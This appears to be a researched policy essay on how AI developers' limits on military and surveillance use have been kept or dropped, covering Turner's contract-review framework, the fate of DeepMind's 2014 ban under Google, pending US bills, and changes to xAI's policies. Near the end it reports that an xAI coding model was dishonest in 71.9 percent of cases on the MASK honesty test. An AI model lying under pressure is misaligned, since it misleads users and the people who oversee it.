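The claim about secrecy is strongest for contracts. Lawfare points out that prototype agreements lack ordinary procurement's default procedure for settling disputes, so outsiders who don't know which kind of agreement a company signed cannot tell whether its red lines are enforceable. But secrecy would also hinder outside enforcers, since an inspector without a security clearance would have no more access to a classified network than a journalist has.

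The premise about cost needs some correction, because OpenAI's Pentagon contract was tiny beside its revenue and turning it down would have cost little in sales. Anthropic risked far more because officials threatened to punish it. A law that applied to every American supplier would stop less scrupulous domestic rivals from gaining an advantage, but it would do nothing about Chinese competitors. It would protect a company from official retaliation only if it also limited what the government could demand, which is a good reason for the law to bind the state as well.

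### Turner's framework for a single company

The most detailed proposal is Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), which he designed with Google in mind. It sets out two standards for what a company's AI may do and a review body to check contracts against them.

The standard on force requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgment about each engagement that could endanger people. A system fails this standard if it produces too many recommendations, or produces them too quickly, for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if an officer formally approves each one. The standard therefore covers decision support, which Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons does not. It would probably also rule out firing a Harpy at crewed radar sites, because nobody assesses each site before the munition dives.

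The standard exempts automatic defences against missiles, drones and other munitions already in flight. This exemption would cover both examples Michael used against Anthropic, missile defence and protecting a base from drones. So a fairly strict rule can allow for these cases without a separate negotiation over each.

The surveillance standard bars using AI to turn bulk data, including data bought from brokers, into profiles of people whom investigators have not already identified for reasons specific to them. Analysing an individual would require specific legal process from a federal judge if that person is in the United States, or is a US citizen or permanent resident abroad. This would rule out what Amodei feared, whether or not government lawyers call it surveillance.

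Turner ties these standards to where the model runs. Work that involves targeting or profiling could use only systems that the developer can monitor and can suspend within 72 hours. On networks cut off from the developer, customers would get narrow models for jobs such as translation or maintenance. Researchers would first strip out other abilities until restoring them would not be worthwhile. Licences for these models would expire after a year.

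A contract that might breach a standard would go through several steps:

- A review body of seven senior staff examines it before signing, normally within ten working days. Four of the seven come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with government.
- If the body finds a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to go ahead, and they must explain why in writing.
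- If six of the seven members still object, or five where the breach concerns the use of force, the matter goes to a committee of the company's board. The committee does not have to act.
- A yearly report tells all staff who work on the relevant AI how often leaders overrode the body.

Employees could also ask whether a project they work on complies. If leaders had overridden a finding that it did not, the company could not make them keep working on it.

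The review body cannot block a contract, and the company can dissolve it after 30 days' notice to staff. Turner chose this design so that leaders could not disarm the body "as quietly as Google's 2018 principles were". It makes dropping a promise in secret harder, but it doesn't stop a chief executive who is willing to drop one in front of the staff.

The public would see even less than the staff. A company lawyer would sit in on the body's discussions so that legal privilege would keep its findings from people who sue, unless the company chose to release them. Turner presents the privilege as a selling point for management, along with the protection a record of careful checks would give in court. He cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and notes that no court has yet held an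 AI supplier liable on a similar theory. Lawsuits are a form of outside enforcement, but the privilege would weaken them by hiding the best evidence.

The Pentagon would probably refuse these terms. Turner expected that it "wouldn't want terms at all". The framework also requires the developer to keep the power to suspend its systems, a power that Trump's June memorandum is meant to remove. A company could comply with both the framework and the memorandum only if the head of the agency granted an exception. If only one company adopted the framework, it could therefore end up in Anthropic's position, which is presumably why Turner also asks how the framework might inform legislation.

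### Staff and trustees as enforcers

Employees at Google DeepMind are trying to win some of the same protections through a union. Fortune (2026) reports that their demands include restoring the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, an independent body to oversee ethics, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) records that members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition in May. Management declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

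Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a ballot on union recognition was approaching among about 1,200 DeepMind staff in London. The union will win the right to negotiate for them if more vote for it than against. DeepMind's lawyers, Steinhorn reports, say negotiations would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law gives this argument some support, because a union recognised through the statutory procedure has a default right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate about weapons.

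The demands also differ in how much they would achieve. A right to refuse protects the conscience of the person who uses it, but the company can give the work to someone else unless many people refuse or the skill is rare. An ethics body could affect the contract itself, although its independence would depend on who appoints its members and who pays for it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, illustrates this risk because Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it, as Just Security points out.

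Whistleblowers could tell the public when a company breaks its word, but only if their contracts let them speak. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contract for researchers banned them for life from disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military work, made the contract public, and the company then began considering changes to the clause, including for people who had already signed it.

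Employees seem to have less influence over military contracts than they did at the time of Project Maven. In 2026 more than 580 Google employees asked the company to refuse a classified Pentagon deal, but Google signed it, The Next Web reported.

Steinhorn argues that DeepMind's researchers still have leverage because they are hard to replace, which she says is why the company has avoided layoffs for years. Her interviewees are union supporters and a former organiser, who have reason to be optimistic. Some of them also want to organise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. Access makes it easier to build a union but doesn't give members a say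 over contracts.

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which it created in 2023. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. They can therefore replace directors who abandon the company's mission, but they do not approve individual contracts. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

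A commenter on Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) suggested that these trustees explain why Anthropic stood firm and Google did not. This may be partly right, because executives can refuse a customer more easily when the board does not answer only to investors. But Amodei announced the refusal himself, and a determined chief executive would explain it just as well. It would be a clearer test of the trust if the company's leaders wanted to give way and the trustees did not.

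### Where binding rules stand in late 2026

Several Democratic senators responded to the Anthropic dispute with bills. By 11 March Adam Schiff was drafting limits on AI in warfare and surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) announced the AI Guardrails Act, which it said would ban the use of AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and the use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.

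The bill's wording is looser than that description. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as barring autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same phrase and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The bill's surveillance passage also allows monitoring that has a legal reason.

In June, Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that she had no co-sponsors when she announced it and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

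Chris Coons and Jack Reed had more success with their Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act. The bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). It would also ban using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States.

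Coons and Reed's limit would lapse once models became reliable enough, and so would Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) instead argues that militaries must keep certain choices under human control "regardless of the merits" of AI. Someone who objects in principle to machines deciding to kill people should prefer this kind of rule, because a reliability threshold only postpones what they object to.

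The Senate Armed Services Committee based the AI section of its defence bill on the Coons-Reed proposal. The Arms Control Association found that the proposal's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Mark Kelly added to keep human authority over lethal force. A commander can hold "ultimate" responsibility for a weapon without approving each shot, so the provision may not change much in practice. Slotkin told NOTUS that limits on AI would not have been in the bill's starting text if they were controversial. That makes them more likely to pass, but may also mean they require little of the Pentagon.

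None of this was law by early December. The full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). That month the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The bill remained a draft on 9 December. Myers (2026) reports in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* that Congress was ready to use it to restrain Hegseth on other matters, including the war with Iran.

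The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. A product that also has civilian uses must still meet the Act's requirements for those uses. The Act could therefore regulate a company's office software but not a targeting system that the same company sells to a European army.

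The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Government experts have met under the convention since 2017. They received a mandate to set out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but not to negotiate a treaty. They decide by consensus, so any participating state can block the result. In June 2026, the UN held separate, informal exchanges of views in Geneva on military AI more widely, including decision support, which the weapons talks largely leave aside.

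### Permissive laws and unverifiable treaties

Legislators may permit what a company would refuse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The Senate committee wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Congress is promoting these weapons while it debates how to limit them. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in how they would protect civilians.

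A developer can still promise more than a weak law requires. Turner's framework would keep the stricter of the two standards, and would drop its own only if Congress set equally strong rules with independent enforcement. But a permissive statute would help Michael, because a company could no longer argue that Congress had never considered the question.

Treaties on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because autonomy depends largely on software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for an operator's approval, and an army could change the setting after they leave. The record of arms treaties without inspections is mixed. A 1995 protocol to the same UN convention banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and states have largely complied. The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons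 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Autonomous weapons seem closer to the biological weapons case, since they are expected to bring large military advantages and cheating would be easy to hide.

Verification is easier under a national law that binds suppliers. A government can require a company to keep records and show them to inspectors with security clearance, and it can fine the company if it refuses. Such a law would work less well when the government enforcing it is also the customer that wants the limit removed. In that case, it would be of little use without courts or a legislature willing to act against their own armed forces.

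## Whether DeepMind's ban on military use survived its sale to Google

DeepMind is the main example of an AI developer that ruled out military work and then changed owner. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that no armed force would use its technology. Google now sells DeepMind's models to armed forces, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use them on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The ban ended in stages over about ten years, with a different kind of limit changing at each stage.

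### The terms of the 2014 sale

Because other buyers were interested, DeepMind's founders could ask Google for unusual conditions. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Facebook and Elon Musk also wanted the company. Hassabis went to see Mark Zuckerberg partly to hurry Google along. Google paid £400 million, about $658 million.

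Hassabis described one of those conditions in 2015. Turner quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. This was a term in a contract with DeepMind's buyer, not with a customer. It was so broad that, on a plain reading, it would have stopped an army from using DeepMind's software to schedule lorry repairs.

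Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know how long the term was meant to last, whether the parties could drop it by consent, or what the founders could do if Google broke it. The evidence that the term existed is Hassabis's own description of it and an interview ten years later. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, said to him that he had signed a contract barring military use, Hassabis answered the question without disputing the claim.

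The ban on military use covered only DeepMind's own technology. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain in California, whose researchers were under no such restriction as far as is publicly known.

### The ethics board and the failed bid for autonomy

Hassabis also spent much of 2013 negotiating for DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, with Google's money and computers but "without losing control", according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843. An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale. According to a timeline by the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch, reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026), the board met once, informally, in 2015, and Google and DeepMind then effectively abandoned it.

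The board could have checked whether Google was keeping the ban on military use. Without the board, the founders were best placed to object, and they now worked for Google.

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win back some legal autonomy. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the negotiations in late April 2021. A board made up mostly of Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

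The limits on military use did not change in 2021. But a legally separate DeepMind might have been able to hold Google to the terms of the sale, and after the talks on separation failed, it had little prospect of doing so.

Hassabis has since played down the loss, arguing that such a board would probably fail when the pressure was greatest. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with worse incentives, because he owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and sees himself as part of the company. Hassabis may well be right that boards often fail, but members of a failed board can still resign and explain why. If an executive gives way in a private meeting, there may be no record of it.

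### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google's first big dispute over military AI was about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Google supplied open-source machine-learning software and engineers to help use it. So far as is known, the dispute did not involve DeepMind's technology. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. Outside researchers joined the protest with an open letter that, according to Fortune (2018), described such contracts at Google, Microsoft and Amazon as "a dangerous alliance" between the technology industry and one country's military. Google's management resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract.

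That June Google published its AI Principles, which listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance under "Applications we will not pursue". Unlike the sale agreement, the list was public, so anyone could quote it back to the company.

Unlike the 2014 term, the 2018 list applied to all of Google, including Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing and AI to businesses and governments. But it banned much less military activity. It did not rule out military customers, so Google could still sell an army software for recruitment or maintenance. The stricter 2014 ban presumably still covered DeepMind's technology, but only the 2018 list was public. In summer 2018 DeepMind also signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which covered even less military activity than the list.

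The principles did affect what Google sold. Later in 2018, it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing a possible conflict with the principles and its lack of some government certifications the contract required. The episode shows that Google took the principles seriously, but not that it would have withdrawn because of them alone.

### The merger with Google Brain

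In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. The laboratory builds Gemini, the family of models that Google uses throughout its products and sells to customers through Google Cloud.

The merger did not change any published limit, but it made the 2014 term very hard to apply. If "technology coming out of DeepMind" includes everything the merged laboratory makes, Google would have to keep Gemini from every military and intelligence service. If the phrase means only what the original company built, it covers less each year as newer models replace the old ones. Google has not explained which reading it accepts, or whether the term is still in force. When Perrigo mentioned to Hassabis that DeepMind had restructured since the sale, Hassabis did not say whether that had ended the ban.

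Some employees thought Google was already breaking its word. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end military customers' access to its technology and set up a body to prevent military use in future. TIME reported the letter that August. Much of the staff's concern was about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Earlier that year Google had fired more than two dozen employees for protesting against Nimbus, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

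Perrigo wrote that by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. By then the ban, as Hassabis worded it in 2015, had failed in practice. It is harder to tell whether Google broke the 2018 principles, because a cloud contract with a defence ministry breaks them only if the AI is used for weapons or abusive surveillance, and Google's customers do not publish how they use it.

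### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google took down the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google could change this public principle without anyone else's agreement.

| Google's 2018 list | Google's principles since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| No weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No ban |
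| No surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No ban |
| No technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, the benefits must substantially outweigh it | The likely benefits must substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| No technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and other checks to keep the work in line with international law and human rights |

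Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. Hassabis replied, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental idea had always been to weigh benefits against harms, with a high bar, and to respect international law and human rights.

He has a point about half of the list. Google kept the 2018 weighing test and reference to international law in some form. But in 2018 it also excluded weapons whatever the result of the weighing, and it has since dropped that exclusion. Turner's objection is that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. A company can still refuse weapons work after weighing each case, but outsiders can hardly check whether it properly weighed the benefits and risks of a secret contract, whereas they can check whether it has kept to a ban.

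Hassabis also gave Perrigo reasons for the update, which he would seem not to need if nothing had changed. One was the need to defend democratic values, which was also a theme of the announcement. Another was that working with governments helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He also said that open-source models had made good AI available to anyone for any purpose, so he treated "commoditized technology" differently from bespoke work. He named cyber defence and biosecurity as areas for bespoke work, and thought Google had something like a moral duty to help there because it was the best in the world.

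Most people who object to AI weapons would not object to biosecurity work, but Hassabis's distinction leaves the standard product almost unrestricted. Gemini on a military network is largely the same product that Google sells to everyone else, and an officer can ask it about targets without Google doing any custom work.

Google soon had more to gain from dropping its weapons ban. On 28 May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had authorised two of its products for secret workloads, including an appliance that runs without an internet connection. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that customers could use Gemini at the secret and top secret levels. Such approvals usually take many months, so Google probably began seeking them while the ban was still on its website.

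### The classified agreement of April 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, some Google DeepMind employees guessed that their company would be next. Turner organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, to oppose any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer reports more than 100. He chose Dean because he thought Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not the loss of one or two irreplaceable people.

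Dean went further in public than any other Google executive. On 9 March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, along with employees of other AI companies. According to a New York Times report that Turner reproduces, this worried some officials, who remembered Maven and feared that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. Staff pressure may therefore have delayed the agreement by making the Pentagon, rather than Google, hesitate.

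Turner writes that senior managers assured him throughout March that Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" contract. He wrote a memo arguing that the leaders would sign one, citing Google's many government contracts and the monopoly cases against it. He also sent Hassabis his framework for reviewing contracts. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment.

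On 27 April, Google signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose". More than 600 employees had just written to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract.

This time Google gave up contract terms and control over model-level restrictions. The agreement includes a sentence on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but lawyers who read it doubt that Google could enforce that sentence. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. It did not need to change its public principles, because it had already removed the passages that would have conflicted with the agreement.

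The staff learned of the deal from the news. According to Transformer, Google came closest to announcing it in a routine newsletter, in which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful use but didn't mention a contract. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

### Google's defence of the deal

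Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. It could also argue that it was following the industry. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and refusing carried serious legal and business risks. The government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that these risks were real. Google sells far more to the federal government than Anthropic does, so it had more to lose from similar treatment.

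The company also told the BBC that it still reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and usage policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. There is some evidence that these reviews have an effect. Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, a decision that Turner himself calls good.

A drone contract is easy to assess, though, because the buyer has said what it wants to build. Under the agreement for classified networks, the Pentagon can use Gemini in ways it never describes to Google. Reviewers must decide whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, but for these uses they would know neither. They could still reject the whole contract because they considered the unknown uses too dangerous, but Google evidently decided otherwise.

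One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. He was more worried that such contracts would become normal before better models arrived, and that companies would then find it hard to tighten the terms. No public evidence shows that anyone has used Gemini in a weapon. The agreement therefore has not been shown to violate the wording Google published in 2018, at least if "directly facilitate injury" excludes help with planning and intelligence.

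It is similarly unclear whether the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons rules out selling a general model without forbidding its use in such weapons. A signatory could say that it doesn't. Turner argues that a company cannot plead ignorance if it supplies its best AI to an army that wants autonomous weapons and gives up any say over how the army uses it. His reading seems the more natural one for a company, since the Pentagon had told every supplier what it was asking for. His argument is weaker against an individual researcher who works on, say, protein structures.

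### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June and published his long account in July. At the time he knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that Mayrhofer had come to see his resignation as "unavoidable".

Dean left in early August. Turner updated his essay to say that Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, but that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. There were other reasons to leave that summer. A few days later, Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described a laboratory with several serious problems. Dean may have left because of the contract, or he may simply have wanted to do something else after a quarter of a century at Google.

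Two resignations in October were clearly about military work. Kirsch, the researcher who had compiled the timeline of DeepMind's governance, told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI safely in classified settings. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, first questioned her role because of Nimbus. She stopped work the day after news of the April agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October, and she wrote in a farewell letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

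The BBC also reported that other employees had left or were preparing to, but gave no total, so it is impossible to tell whether Google has lost a handful of people over the deal or a noticeable part of its research staff.

### Employee pressure in 2018 and 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures against it | Thousands | More than 600 before Google signed; about 1,000 by early May |
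| Resignations | Several | At least four people who publicly objected to it: Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori |
| Google's decision | Let the contract lapse | Signed and kept the contract |
| Effect on the principles | Google published a ban on weapons | None; the ban had gone the year before |
| Other companies | Palantir and others took over the work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |

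Google's staff won in 2018 with a larger petition than the one that failed in 2026, but size is probably not the main reason the outcomes differed. By 2026, Google had made protest harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards. Redundancies across the industry have made people more anxious about their jobs, and some employers now hope that AI will replace engineers. The dismissals over Nimbus also showed staff that they could lose their jobs for protesting. Many did not know there was anything to protest about, because Google had never told them it was negotiating.

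Military work has also become harder for engineers to refuse. They could decline to join Maven because it was a separate project, but most of Google DeepMind works on Gemini, and an engineer who makes it better at reading documents also makes it better at reading intercepted ones. Objectors had no particular task to boycott, so they could avoid contributing only by leaving the company or changing fields.

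The government's behaviour was perhaps the largest difference. Nobody in Washington threatened to ruin Google for leaving Maven, but in 2026 Pichai had to weigh an unhappy staff against an administration that had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. Even a petition several times larger might not have changed his decision.

Turner's theory that a few irreplaceable people could have stopped the deal remains untested. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but this is a guess, and Google could have ignored such a threat. Dean left three months after the signing, and the agreement stayed in place.

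### Why nobody could enforce the promise

The founders' ban was stricter than anything Google published later, but it restrained the company less. Google gave up Maven and wrote its 2018 principles because thousands of people could see what it was doing and object. Once the principles were published, people could also object that Google was breaking its own rules. They could not do this with the sale agreement because its terms were not public. An employee who suspected in 2024 that an army was using DeepMind's models could quote only a remark from an old interview.

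A contract term normally works because the other party can sue if it is broken. Here the other party was DeepMind's owners, who either became Google employees or were bought out. Early investors made a 5,000 per cent return, according to *DeepMind and Google*, and had no obvious reason to care what happened next. DeepMind became a subsidiary, and subsidiaries do not generally sue their parent companies. The agreement could have given an outsider, such as a charity, the right to inspect and to sue, but there is no sign that it did.

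It's also possible that Google never broke the contract, because the founders agreed to release it from the ban, perhaps in exchange for something else, or because the term expired. If Google ignored a binding clause, it wronged the people who sold it the company, but if Hassabis consented, he shares responsibility for dropping the protection he once advertised. His answers to Perrigo fit consent better than breach, since he defended the change as his own and did not complain of having lost an argument. But as chief executive of a Google subsidiary, he would be unlikely to accuse his employer of breach in a magazine interview.

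*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* is harsher. It argues that Hassabis could have been forgiven if Pichai had overruled him, because Hassabis does not run Google, but that being overruled would not excuse him for telling people that nothing had changed.

After the sale, people outside the laboratory made the decisions that mattered. Pichai refused to give DeepMind autonomy. Google Cloud, whose job is to sell as much as it can, looks for the customers, and the researchers who build the models may never learn who uses them. One researcher told Nolan that his improvements "might be used in very different ways with not enough oversight to harm people". A ban on military use was fairly easy to keep in 2014, because DeepMind had hardly anything to sell and its staff knew roughly where their work went. It became much harder once their work went into a product with its own sales force.

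### Did the sale cause the change?

Google published a weapons ban four years after buying DeepMind and kept it for more than six years, so the sale did not lead directly to Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Most of what changed in the meantime happened outside the company: language models became valuable to armies, relations between the great powers got worse, and the Pentagon began to insist on unrestricted use. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same pressures. OpenAI, which was never part of a larger company, signed with the Pentagon two months before Google did.

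An independent DeepMind would also have needed a lot of money. Mallaby says Google eventually spent nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research in London. Other investors would also have wanted a return, and defence contracts are one way to provide it. Hassabis might have chosen military work anyway, since he now readily argues for it. But it is hard to know how far he would hold those views without his decade at Google.

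Anthropic's example points the other way, because it shows that a developer whose founders remain in charge can refuse. DeepMind's founders cared enough about military use to make a ban on it a condition of the sale when they had several buyers to choose from. Had they kept control, Hassabis could at least have refused the Pentagon himself, as Amodei did, whereas under Google he could only advise Pichai to refuse.

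The sale therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to the change rather than caused it. It made DeepMind's ban contractual but took away the founders' power to insist on it. They might have recovered some of that power if the autonomy talks had succeeded in 2021, when they still wanted a separate company and Gemini did not yet exist.

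## What happened to weapons pledges at other companies that changed owner

The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought, had obtained a promise on military use but gave up the power to insist on it. xAI and three robotics organisations have also been sold since making public statements about weapons, but none of these sales clearly ended a promise. xAI had promised very little about weapons. The robotics organisations had promised more, but their buyers had less reason than Google to want to end those promises.

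### xAI's changes of owner

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Two years later it merged with X, the social network he already owned. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, and took the name SpaceXAI, according to Wallstreetcn's *马斯克跟AI分手！SpaceXAI又改名了*. SpaceX went public on the Nasdaq on 12 June, according to a photograph in KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*. The second new name, SpaceXSI, followed President Trump's call to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Chu (2026), *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

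Musk ran xAI before and after each of these deals, so its history, unlike DeepMind's, can't show what happens when a founder loses control. It is an example of a developer joining a company that already depends on military customers, since SpaceX launches military satellites and sells governments a satellite service called Starshield.

### A usage policy that hardly changed

The usage policy that xAI (2025) put into effect on 2 January 2025, before any of the deals, barred customers from developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" and from "critically harming human life". It did not mention guns, bombs, drones or armed forces. The version that SpaceXSI (2026) applies from 14 August 2026 keeps both bans in almost the same words and also does not mention conventional weapons.

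Taken literally, xAI's ban on critically harming human life would rule out any lethal military operation, even a lawful one. That would include the strikes on Iran in which the military reportedly used Grok, xAI's family of models. The company evidently doesn't read the ban that way, since by February 2026 it had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use. Both versions of the usage policy also forbid espionage, which is the main work of several Pentagon agencies. Either the Pentagon has separate terms that override the policy, or nobody expects it to comply in full.

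The newer version adds one rule that could matter for weapons, a ban on "high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety". That phrase would plainly describe a machine choosing whom to shoot. But the policy's examples are decisions about credit, jobs, housing and medical care, and the ban appears in a list of illegal uses. A customer with a lawful autonomous weapon could argue that the ban was never meant to cover it.

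xAI's wording on weapons stayed the same through all three deals, mainly because it covered so little. It had no rule on conventional weapons, so the company could sell to an army without rewriting it.

### A safety framework that lost its numbers

xAI's safety framework changed more. The company's first attempt, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), came out in February 2025 and applied only to future models not yet in development. xAI planned to update it within three months. The framework of xAI (2025) dated 20 August arrived after six, and it contained two numerical limits. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

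The company exceeded the second limit almost at once. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a week later xAI announced a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the result did not raise serious concerns because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. The framework had no exemption for coding models, though xAI may be right about the risk. At the time, xAI was still independent of SpaceX and had no public shareholders, so neither can have caused the lapse.

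A comparison of the last framework before the SpaceX purchase, which xAI (2025) updated on 30 December, with the one that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, 18 days after the listing, shows changes in both directions:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | No figure |
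| Requests that trigger heightened safeguards | Those with a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, mass-destruction weapons or major cyberattacks | Those showing intent to develop, use or spread mass-destruction weapons |
| Exception for trusted customers | Vetted users, including large businesses under contract, for benign or beneficial purposes | No such exception, but government agencies may still get fuller versions of a model |
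| Staff who report problems | Anonymous reports, with protection from retaliation | Staff may escalate incidents; no mention of protection |
| Decision to release | Benefits may outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark | Only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Theft of the model | Security against motivated non-state actors | Security planning also covers state-sponsored actors |

The two lost limits were weak, since a model could lie in nearly half the tests and still pass. But they were numerical, so an outsider could use xAI's published results to show that the company had missed one. An outsider would have much more trouble disputing a company's judgment that a risk is "acceptable", especially when the company sets the criteria. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and that requirement is harder for regulators to enforce when the commitments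 are vague.

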